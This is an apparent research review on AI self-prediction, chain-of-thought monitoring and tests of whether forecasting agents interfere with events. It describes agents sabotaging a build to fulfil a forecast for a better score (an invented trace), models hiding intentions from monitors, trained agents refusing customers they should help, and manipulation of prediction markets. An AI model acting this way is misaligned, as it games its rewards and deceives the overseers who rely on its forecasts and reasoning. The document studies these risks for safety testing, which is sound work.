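The modern argument about how well language models predict their own behaviour began with *Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues. They trained models to predict simple features of their own answers, such as the second character. A model trained this way predicted its own behaviour better than a different model did after training on the same record of that behaviour. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on information about itself that an outside observer doesn't have. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

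Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models for privileged access without special training. In one task, a model predicts the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in the reply it is about to give. In another, it reads its own reply and identifies which of five similarly worded questions produced it. Across four tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

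GPT-5.2 read an ethical dilemma with two options and predicted, without writing any reasoning, which it would choose after reasoning. These predictions were closer to its eventual choices than the answers it gave when told to choose immediately. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour. But their measure of closeness heavily penalises overconfidence. If a model chooses the first option 70 per cent of the time after reasoning, a quick answer that puts 99 per cent on that option gets a penalty of about 0.78, while one that puts 50 per cent on it gets only 0.08. Asking for a prediction could therefore have improved the score merely by making the model less confident, even if it had no self-knowledge.

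In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked models what would have changed their behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 read a program containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function produces. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The researchers collected thousands of such cases and trained models to judge, from a transcript and a proposed edit, whether the edit would change what they did.

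The training worked, and the improvement carried over to transcripts from a different source and to a different kind of test. But the trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. To look for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on data about themselves and about each other. Each model's behaviour was just as predictable to the other model as to itself.

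The positive results mostly concern how a model will respond to the current prompt, while the negative ones concern how it tends to behave. An experiment by Blandfort and Pawar supports this division. They repeated Binder's style of training on four models, and Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting features of its next response rose from 46 to 74 per cent. The correlation between its general descriptions of itself and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest, but haven't tested, that a model computes something about its next response while it reads the prompt, and that this computation doesn't represent how often the model does something across many situations.

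Whether the build agent will make a repair now is close to the kind of question models can partly answer about themselves. For how often it makes repairs, the logs are a better source than the agent's own estimate.

### Training on one's own record

A developer could put the logs into the training data. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, using questions that ask whether a statement describes the model. For each group of questions, they measured how often each model answered yes, then trained it to state that figure. They tested how well it predicted its bias towards yes on new groups. This bias is how much more often the model claims a trait when doing so requires answering yes than when it requires answering no.

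Training changed this bias as well as the model's knowledge of it, so the researchers measured the behaviour again afterwards.

| Model | Prediction before training | Prediction after training, against new behaviour | Prediction after training, against old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
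| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The first three columns of figures are correlations. All four models became much better at describing the trait they had trained on. But training also changed Qwen's behaviour, and its descriptions fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, but on these figures Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better. That could happen if its predictions and behaviour had shifted together. The experiment doesn't show whether the behaviour moved towards the predictions or changed only because any training alters a model's behaviour.

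A developer can measure the new behaviour and train again, but the further training may change the behaviour too. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Public forecasts have the same problem, with publication in place of training. Gemma came close to a fixed point in one round of training because its behaviour hardly changed.

The new self-knowledge was also narrow. On the demographic-bias evaluation, the correlation between Gemma's description of itself and its actual behaviour rose by 0.41. But training also made Gemma behave more like other models, which raised the correlation between their average behaviour and Gemma's by 0.12, so only about 0.29 of the gain was specific to Gemma. No model improved consistently across the other evaluations.

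### Forecasting the next few actions

Some developers train agents to forecast their own actions in order to make them better at their tasks. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, add such forecasts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Whenever the agent completes a task, the method trains the model, for each step of that run, to produce the action it took there and the two that followed, without seeing what happened in between. The same model does the forecasting and the acting. When performing tasks, it chooses one action at a time and isn't asked for a forecast.

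The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Tasks | Reinforcement learning alone | With action forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 90.5 | 95.5 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 64.5 | 77.0 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 64.5 | 72.5 |
| Everyday apps (AppWorld, standard tasks) | 41.7 | 55.4 |
| Telecoms customer service | 38.8 | 40.6 |
| Retail customer service | 17.5 | 29.4 |
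| Airline customer service | 26.2 | 16.2 |

These are substantial gains on most tasks, but they measure how well the agent acts and not how well it knows what it will do. The training target isn't really a forecast of its conduct either. Because the method uses only successful runs, the model learns what it does when it succeeds:

P(actions | history, success) ∝ P(actions | history) × P(success | history, actions).

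The build agent makes the repair half the time, but among nights when the build passes, it has made the repair on (0.5 × 0.95)/0.775, or about 61 per cent, of them. An agent that learned only from those nights would put its chance of making the repair at 61 per cent and its overall chance of a pass at about 0.81 instead of 0.775. Since the same model also chooses the actions, learning this target would probably make it repair more often. That is good for the build, but it makes the target more like an intention to repair than a prediction of whether the agent will.

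Failures had made the padlock model's forecasts more accurate, but when Yu and colleagues included failed runs, their agent learned to fail again, and its reward fell to zero within the first few training steps.

The same mechanism did harm in the airline tasks. In 38 per cent of them, the right outcome is to leave the booking database unchanged, so an agent that refuses the customer's request is scored as successful. Early in training, the agent succeeded at 52 per cent of these tasks but only 9 per cent of those that required a change, so most of its successful runs were refusals. Training on the successful runs made the agent expect to refuse, and it began to refuse customers it should have helped. Its success rate on tasks that required a change then fell, so refusals made up a larger share of the runs used in the next round of training.

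Yu and colleagues also trained a forecaster with separate parameters, so that training it couldn't change the agent. They used its forecasts to choose among eight candidate actions for an agent trained by reinforcement learning alone. At an early checkpoint, this raised the agent's success rate on the science tasks from 62.5 to 70 per cent. A developer who wants honest self-forecasts could use the same arrangement to train the forecaster on failures as well as successes, without teaching the agent to fail.

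### Forecasting whether the plan will work

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train an agent to write a forecast before each action. The agent outlines the coming steps, lists keywords it predicts will appear later in its work, and estimates the probability that its current plan will succeed.

If q is that stated probability and I is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the model's reward for the forecast is

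I − (q − I)².

This is the Brier score, turned round so that higher is better, with a bonus for success. If the plan's true chance of success is p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

As with the ordinary Brier score, the agent does best by reporting q = p. Its expected score is then p², which, unlike the ordinary score, always rises with the chance of success. Breaking the build and correctly forecasting failure would earn 0, leaving it alone would earn 0.36, and repairing it would earn about 0.90. The bonus therefore removes the reward for sabotage, but it gives the agent a stake in the outcome, as paying a forecaster for good results would.

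The agent also earns a reward when its predicted keywords appear in its later work. It can earn this reward by correctly predicting what the work will involve, by choosing words that are bound to appear, or by writing a forecast that it then follows as instructions. The reward applies only to the text of the forecast, so training doesn't directly favour later actions that fulfil it. But the agent can read the forecast when it chooses those actions, so a forecast that leads it to use the predicted keywords will score well.

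A 2-billion-parameter model trained with the full method answered 50.6 per cent of search questions correctly, against 49.1 per cent with the same forecasts but ordinary reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, the average rose from 28.4 to 29.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that teaching the model only the format of a forecast produced plausible text with little foresight, and that the forecasts became useful after much more extensive training on records of agents' work. They give examples in which the agent's stated confidence falls after it notices an error. But the main results are task scores, which don't establish how accurate the stated probabilities are.

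Both methods leave it unclear whether the agent is giving a plan or a prediction. "List the actions you will take" could be a request for a plan, which should be a sequence worth carrying out, or for a prediction, which should include the mistakes the agent usually makes. Training that rewards only successful runs teaches the agent to give the plan. A developer who wants a prediction would do better to ask how many of a hundred runs would include a given action, and to score the answer against all of those runs, including the unsuccessful ones.

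### When people predict themselves

Psychologists have long known that a prediction can act somewhat like a commitment. In an experiment Steven Sherman reported in 1980, a caller asked people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if asked. Nearly half predicted that they would. When a different caller later made the request, 31 per cent of those who had made a prediction, whether yes or no, agreed, compared with 4 per cent of people who hadn't made one. Like the models, people predicted that they would behave better than they did, but making the prediction moved their behaviour closer to it.

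Eric Spangenberg and Anthony Greenwald called this the self-prophecy effect in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (1999), and treated it as a way to encourage socially desirable behaviour. Later evidence suggests that the effect is real but much smaller than Sherman's figures. Greenwald and colleagues reported in 1987 that asking people whether they expected to vote made them considerably more likely to vote, but Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich found no such effect when they repeated the experiment with more voters in 2003. In 2015 Angela Rodrigues and colleagues combined randomised trials on health behaviour and estimated the average effect of asking such questions at about 0.09 standard deviations, which is very small. They warned that even this figure might be too high because of unpublished negative results.

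Blandfort and Pawar's results can't show whether language models have a similar tendency, because the models made their predictions in separate conversations from the ones in which they acted. An agent working on a task often has its earlier statements in its context. If it has written that it will leave the build alone, it reads that sentence again when deciding what to do next. A developer could measure the effect by running the same task with and without a request for a prediction. Without that comparison, an agent might seem good at predicting its own behaviour when it was only following its earlier prediction.

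## What a model's written reasoning shows about forecasts and plans

If an agent's forecast turns into a goal while the agent is working, the chain of thought is the obvious place to look for the change. A single line can be ambiguous, so readers also need to check the sentences around it.

### Sorting sentences by what supports them

One way to classify a sentence about the future is to ask, much as Anscombe did, what the agent offers in support of it.

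| Support | Example | What the sentence expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "The fault is still there, so the build may fail." | A forecast |
| Reasons for acting | "The team needs this release, so the build will pass." | An intention |
| An explicit "if I do this" | "If I repair the fault, the build will pass." | An action-conditional forecast |
| Nothing | "The build will fail." | Unclear |

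Evidence for a forecast can include the agent's own habits. For example, "I make this repair about half the time, so the build will probably pass" is an overall forecast, even though it mentions something the agent does.

In the following invented trace, a developer has asked an agent only to estimate whether tonight's build will pass, and the agent knows it will receive a Brier score.

| Sentence in the invented trace | Classification |
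|---|---|
| "Builds with this fault pass about 60 per cent of the time, so this one will probably pass." | Forecast from evidence |
| "If I repair the fault, it will almost certainly pass." | Action-conditional forecast |
| "If I delete the settings file, it will certainly fail." | Action-conditional forecast |
| "A forecast of zero would then get a perfect score." | Action-conditional forecast about the score |
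| "So the build will fail tonight." | Intention |

The sentence about deleting the file is harmless on its own. The problem begins when the agent treats the perfect score as a reason to delete it. The last sentence is phrased as a forecast, but the only evidence in the trace suggests the build will pass, and the build is certain to fail only if the agent deletes the file. A monitor that searched for phrases such as "I will delete" would miss this.

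No research paper since mid-2025 seems to include a real transcript in which a model is asked to forecast an event and reasons about causing it. News coverage or a company's incident report may contain one. The nearest published material may be the training prompt in which Yu and colleagues tell an agent to "plan ahead" and list the next actions it will take "to make progress on the task". The agent's answer could be a plan or a forecast.

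### Settling on an action before announcing it

The classification assumes that the text reflects the model's current decision. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested a similar assumption on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model moved around a 9 × 9 text grid, where it had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and chose to go left, right, up or down.

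The researchers estimated three things:

- **Beliefs.** They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The probes estimated the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open.
- **Values.** They used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to preferences. It gave each state of the game a value that would make the model's actual moves as likely as possible.
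- **Action preferences.** They cut the reasoning off at many points, made the model choose a move immediately, and recorded the probability of each move.

The belief-action gap is the value of the best move minus the value of the move the model made, with both values calculated from the estimated beliefs. It averaged 0.467 when the model moved without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the probes identified the model's exact position 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 13 per cent after. Reasoning seems to have improved the match between values and moves without making the model's beliefs about the grid more accurate. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 45 per cent of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four moves.

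In three cases the model walked into a wall even though, when the researchers asked it separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. An agent can therefore correctly forecast the result of an action and still act as if it hadn't.

Okcu and colleagues defined the commitment point as the earliest point after which the model's preferred move stopped changing. Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. In 753 of these, the researchers also found an explicit commitment in the text, meaning a concluding sentence that named the final move, with no later sentence naming a different one. The preference settled before that sentence in all but one case, by a median of 523 tokens.

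Part of this delay comes from how textual commitment is defined, since a later sentence that mentions another move only to dismiss it would delay the commitment. The commitment point can also be identified only in hindsight. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was still about a 9 per cent chance that its preference would change again. The text did give some warning, because in most decisions the model mentioned a possible move before its preference settled.

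*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three models answering exam-style questions, on problems where reasoning had improved the answer. On average, the answer settled around the middle of the reasoning, and the models often went on hedging and rechecking with almost no effect. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in one model's reasoning, the answer stayed the same in 95 per cent of runs if the changes came after the settling point, but in only 61 per cent if they came before it.

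A model can settle on an answer before its written reasoning reveals it, and the length of the delay depends partly on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer partway through its chain of thought, using either probes on the model's internal activations or a second model that read the text so far. On questions that mainly required recall, the probes could predict the answer well before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, the two methods improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but the probes kept more of an advantage for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

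An agent that writes "I'll delete the settings file" may already have been inclined to delete it for several hundred tokens, and may have written sentences in that time that look like open-minded forecasting. A monitor that reacts only to the announcement can still stop the deletion, because the announcement comes before the action, but the announcement doesn't show when the forecast became a goal.

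### How the text changes the action

The written reasoning influences the model's choice of move, even if the model's preference settles before it announces the move. Okcu and colleagues gave the model one situation along with part of its reasoning from another, where it had made a different move. The model then gave the move that went with the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made in the actual situation only 0.13 to 0.17.

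The researchers could often change the model's preferred move by adding a single sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. This worked every time if the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in about 10 per cent of cases.

Editing the model's activations had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. Replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. Other edits might work better, so the activations at those points may still play a part in the choice.

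These results suggest how a forecast could turn into a goal without the agent deciding that it should. After writing "the build will fail", the agent might pick an action that fits that sentence. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the added sentences recommended moves rather than forecasting events. It also covers only one small model on a single grid with four possible moves. An agent working in a codebase has far more options, and its reasoning may affect its actions differently.

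### Plans that match the action

On a simpler task, models' stated plans closely matched what they did. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had language models bid against each other in sealed auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy here is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Before each bid, the model wrote a short plan. When the plan named a dollar amount, that amount correlated with the bid at 0.97 to 0.99 in all four model families. Plans that said whether to bid below, at or above the item's value matched the bid 83 to 98 per cent of the time.

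This held even when the plan was bad. The most common plan was to bid slightly less than the item was worth to keep a profit margin. That makes sense if winners pay their own bids, but it is a mistake under these rules, and anyone who read the plan could have predicted the mistake.

The plans were a much poorer guide to why the bids changed. In one version, the researchers told the models that a bid determines whether they win and not what they pay. The average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, but none of the 600 plans repeated the point. In another version, they told the models to consider the worst case for each bid. The share of plans that used such language rose from 2 to 43 per cent, with no detectable improvement in the bids. (The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed the same ideas in other words.)

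For the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues chose models that were old by 2026, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they still made enough mistakes to study. The task also made a close match between plan and choice more likely, since the model had to choose one number immediately after writing its plan. An agent that writes "I'll delete the settings file" and deletes it in the next step is in much the same position, so its statement is probably a good guide to what it will do. Its stated reason may be less reliable, and whether a statement counts as a forecast or an intention depends on the reason behind it.

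### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

- **Rationalisation.** The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification for it. Researchers can plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning admits to using it.
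- **Scaffolding.** The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more text, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can alter the text and see whether performance suffers as expected.
- **Hidden codes.** The choice or order of words carries information that a human reader can't see. Researchers can paraphrase the text and see whether the model does worse.

Rationalisation would undermine the classification most, because it makes an intention look like a forecast. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20 per cent of the time. A scoring rule could similarly influence a forecasting agent without the agent mentioning it. The agent might leave a fault in place because a failed build would improve its score, but write only that the fault seemed risky to fix.

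Models also correct mistakes without writing down the correction. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes mathematics problems in which a written step contains an error but the final answer is right, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text. A reader who finds a wrong forecast in an agent's trace therefore can't assume the agent acted on it.

Explanations still carry useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured the improvement as

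(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, an explanation that raised accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent would score 0.25, because it removed a quarter of the errors. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, and replacing the explanations with chains of thought led to the same conclusion. Explanations also helped more when they came from the model itself than when they came from a different model that had given the same answer.

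But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every model that used them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An agent that writes "I only forecast and don't interfere" could be wrong about its own behaviour in the same way.

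*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work which found that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model would probably need a lot of written reasoning to persuade a manager over several days to cancel a release, but it needs very little to delete a file. Written reasoning that shows no sign of a plan is therefore weaker evidence against sabotage like deleting a file.

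The newest models may be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence that it could evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also considers its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible. They warn that penalising particular content in a chain of thought can teach a model to hide a bad intention and keep acting on it. For example, an agent punished for writing about breaking the build could stop writing about it but still break the build just as often.

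### Whether the model has an intention at all

Even if a trace is faithful and contains a plan to break the build, one can ask whether the model intends anything. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a practical view borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a belief or a goal to the extent that treating it as having one helps predict its behaviour. If we know two of a system's beliefs, goals and actions, we can often work out the third. For example, if we see a dog creep towards unattended food, and we know that dogs want food, we can infer that the dog believes nobody is watching.

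This is harder with language models, partly because nobody is sure what their goals are. If an agent deletes a file and the build fails, it may have intended the failure, or it may have been tidying the folder and believed that nothing used the file. Models' apparent beliefs also change easily with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was a different company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim, and concluded that the prompt may have changed its belief. In an ordinary conversation, a model only produces text, so there are no actions to check its statements against. An agent with tools is easier to study because its edits can be checked against what it wrote.

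Role-play also makes a model's written reasoning harder to interpret. In one test, a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the President. The model lied, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a story. A model that thinks a scenario is fictional might write a plan for sabotage without meaning to fool anyone. If it has real tools, though, it can still do harm, because deleting a real file breaks the build even when the model thinks the deletion is part of a story.

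A model can also behave harmfully without planning to. Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor missed. Smith and colleagues suspect this was a trained reflex rather than a scheme. Similarly, if training on live scores had rewarded an agent for leaving faults alone after it forecast a failure, the agent might keep doing so without any sign of it in its reasoning.

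### How much a trace can establish

Smith and colleagues consider cases where a model clearly states an intent to deceive to be generally unambiguous. But they object to assuming that a model is honest when it states no such intent, because anyone who labels examples from the chain of thought alone will count all unstated deception as honest. Similarly, a stated plan to cause an event is generally clear evidence of that plan, but a model may also have plans it doesn't state.

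Suppose an agent intends to break the build on 1 per cent of nights. On those nights its trace states the plan 20 per cent of the time, and on other nights something that looks like such a plan appears 0.1 per cent of the time, perhaps because the agent is role-playing. If a reader finds a plan, the probability that the agent intends to break the build is

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.67.

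If the reader finds no plan, it is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.008.

Finding a plan raises the probability from 1 per cent to 67 per cent, while finding none lowers it only to 0.8 per cent. If the agent stated its plans 90 per cent of the time, finding none would lower the probability to about 0.1 per cent. A developer can't estimate how often the agent states its plans from the traces alone, because unstated plans don't appear in them. The developer would need another way to detect interference, such as comparing what the agent does when it can affect the event with what it does when it can't.

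## Testing agents on events they can affect

To find out whether forecasting an event makes an agent more likely to interfere with it, a tester has to choose an event that the agent can change. Designers of forecasting benchmarks instead choose events that the agent cannot change, so that only better judgement can improve its score.

### What forecasting benchmarks leave out

Murphy used a sample of 400 questions from ForecastBench, a typical forecasting benchmark. Half came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half asked whether a figure such as a share price would be higher on a later date. The agent's tools could only gather information, so it couldn't buy shares or publish anything. The events were also already over, so the main risk was leakage of information from after the forecast date. Even after several filters, an audit flagged such information in 1.5 per cent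 of the remaining search results. *ForecastCompass* (2026) similarly gives the agent evidence from before the event and has it return a probability for each possible outcome.

An agent that would tamper with any event within its reach would get the same score on these benchmarks as one that never interfered. Which events are within reach depends partly on the agent's tools. For example, some ForecastBench questions use data from Wikipedia, and an agent that could edit Wikipedia might be able to change the answers.

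No evaluation published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have a language-model agent forecast an event it can influence and then measure whether the agent interferes. AI companies may have run such tests privately. One of the few studies that come close is *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), in which a model plays a character in a trust game. The model forecasts how much money it will send to a partner and then plays. Its average error grew almost steadily as the forecasts extended from one round to six. The model alone decides how much to send, but the study measured only how well its forecasts matched its actions, not whether forecasting changed those actions.

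*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) asked models to predict how well 288 ideas would work on eight machine-learning tasks. The researchers also varied which model implemented the ideas. A model that had predicted failure could make the prediction come true by implementing the idea badly, but the study focused on accuracy and whether models favour their own ideas.

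Other researchers test for interference without focusing on forecasts. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. A test of forecasting agents could use a similar setting and also ask the agents for a forecast.

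### Moving a price and moving an event

Prediction market traders can already interfere with forecasts and events. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents is a forecast of about 60 per cent. A trader can push the price up by buying contracts, which changes the forecast but usually not the event. A trader who owns contracts can also profit by making the event happen.

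In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 markets on the platform Manifold to have their price raised by 5 percentage points, lowered by 5 points or left alone. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders or if another platform offered the same question.

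*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which wealthy traders with biased views also shifted prices temporarily. The distortion was larger and lasted longer when other traders followed the market price. Such a shift could affect an election if voters saw the price and changed their votes, but researchers haven't established whether this happens.

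A distorted price can also mislead an AI forecaster. Murphy's agent receives the current market price with each market question, which substantially improves its forecasts. Someone who moved the price by 5 points might therefore move the agent's forecast too. The forecast could then be wrong even if the agent was not trying to influence anything.

Traders in five-minute Bitcoin contracts seem to have gone further and changed the event. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, a study first released in June 2026, examined a contract on Polymarket that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. A manipulator can profit as follows:

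1. Buy contracts that pay if the price rises.
2. In the last few seconds, buy enough Bitcoin on a large exchange to push its price above the starting level.
3. Collect $1 for each contract.
4. Sell the Bitcoin, probably at a small loss as the price falls back.

The trader profits if the contracts earn more than it costs to push Bitcoin's price. Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026, which let Dai and colleagues compare trading before and after. On Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50 per cent after the launch. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in periods when the contract was priced near even, where a small push could decide the result. About a quarter of the price movement in those periods reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news about Bitcoin should have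 lasted.

Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of periods with the most unusual last-second trading, about 1,600 in all, without looking at the contract's price or result. A side that the market gave at least a 90 per cent chance just before the end lost 1 per cent of the time in ordinary periods, but 34 per cent of the time in suspicious periods when the late trading ran against it. This late trading is unlikely to have come from contract sellers buying Bitcoin to protect themselves, because they have almost no risk left once the result looks nearly certain.

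The study identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, out of about 243,000 that traded the contract. Over two months, those 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods and roughly broke even in the others. This estimate is less secure than the evidence of manipulation. Polymarket's trades are public, but the study had no data on who placed the orders on Binance, so it identified manipulators by their profits, and some of them may just have been lucky.

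In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and it soon set the averaging window to the last 60 seconds. A ten-second push then had only a sixth of its former effect. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and the pushes that remained no longer changed who won. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the switch made $8,000 in the 79 days after. Traders who had only been lucky would also have stopped winning, so the change in the pushes is better evidence than the change in profits.

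As in this study, a tester can compare an agent's behaviour with and without the opportunity to interfere, and check whether the agent interferes most often where doing so would make the most difference. Testing an agent is easier in some ways, because the tester can assign the opportunity at random and record everything the agent does.

### A test with two identical servers

The test should use an event where nobody has a reason to prefer either outcome. The software build is a poor choice because a passing build is better than a failing one, and an agent may repair a fault simply to be helpful. The following design uses invented numbers.

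1. Simulate a company with two identical servers, East and West. Each night a scheduling program runs a batch of dummy records on one of them. It chooses East 60 per cent of the time, but a setting can raise this to 95 per cent or lower it to 5.
2. Check these probabilities by running the simulation many times without the agent, with the setting untouched and then with each value forced.
3. Give the agent an unrelated job that brings it across the setting, such as summarising error logs stored in the same folder.
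4. Randomly decide whether the agent can edit the setting and whether someone asks it for a forecast. If someone does, also randomly decide whether to reward accuracy.
5. In each run that includes a forecast, ask for only one of the three kinds: no-action, action-conditional or overall.
6. Use the system's own logs to record any change to the setting, and any attempt to change it when it is locked.

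The agent should be asked for only one forecast per run, because the questions can influence it. Someone who asks "How likely is East if you change the setting?" also tells the agent that it could change the setting. The main comparison should therefore use runs where the only question is which server the batch will use.

The simplest way to reward accuracy is to tell the agent that it will receive a Brier score. If the agent can revise its forecast until the batch runs, it can improve its expected score by choosing East, just as the build agent could by making the repair. This test shows how the agent responds to an incentive it has been told about. To find out what the agent would learn from the incentive, the developer would have to train a copy of it on these scores and repeat the test, much as Krueger and colleagues did with far simpler models.

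The tester can compare the agent's forecasts with the measured frequencies. The no-action forecast should be 0.6, and the forecast for setting East should be 0.95. The overall forecast is harder to check because an agent with no reason to touch the setting will rarely do so, which makes the right answer close to 0.6 as well. The tester can solve this with a separate set of runs in which the agent knows that it will later open a work order, and that half of these orders tell it to choose East while the rest don't mention the setting. Its overall forecast should then be 0.775. An agent that answers 0.6 has failed to account for its own likely action, which is a forecasting error and not a sign that it wants to interfere.

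The simulation should have no connection to real systems, since a test with dummy records doesn't need internet access. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests and introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

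### Giving the agent a random forecast

Suppose an agent forecasts East and then sets the server to East. The forecast may have caused the action, or the agent may already have been inclined to choose East and based its forecast on that. Comparing forecasts with actions can't distinguish these explanations.

A tester can find out whether a forecast influences an agent's choice by assigning the forecast at random. The tester collects forecasts that the agent made in earlier runs, some favouring East and some favouring West, then tosses a coin to decide which kind to place in the agent's context, as a note it appears to have written earlier in the same job. If agents with an East note choose East more often than agents with a West note, the note must be responsible, because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Rasooly and Rozzi's random bets work on the same principle.

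The note might still have an effect for reasons other than the forecast. Naming a server could be enough to influence the agent, just as a neutral sentence sometimes changed the small model's preferred move in the grid game. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends placebo comparisons in tests of agents that plan by imagining outcomes, because much of the benefit comes from restating what the agent already knows. A placebo here could be a note such as "I have finished reading East's error log", which names a server but makes no forecast.

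Testers can also attribute the same forecast to a colleague and compare the results. If only the agent's own forecasts affect its actions, it may be trying to be consistent or to prove itself right. If a colleague's forecasts have the same effect, the agent may be treating any forecast as a hint about what people want.

### Calculating the effect

The measure is the rate at which the agent acts towards the forecast outcome, minus the rate at which it acts towards that outcome when nobody has requested a forecast. If these rates are r₁ and r₀, from n₁ and n₀ runs, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference is

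(r₁ − r₀) ± 1.96 × √[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₀(1 − r₀)/n₀].

Runs without a forecast have no forecast outcome, so the tester needs a rule for which outcome to count. When the agent makes its own forecast, the tester can use the outcome the agent usually predicts in the same scenario with the setting locked. If the agent always predicts East there, the tester counts changes towards East. For the random notes, the tester can toss a coin for each run without a note and count changes towards the server chosen by the toss.

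In the invented results below, each condition has 400 runs with an editable setting. In the runs without a forecast or note, the agent chose East 24 times and West 16 times. The coin flip matched the agent's choice in 20 of those 40 runs.

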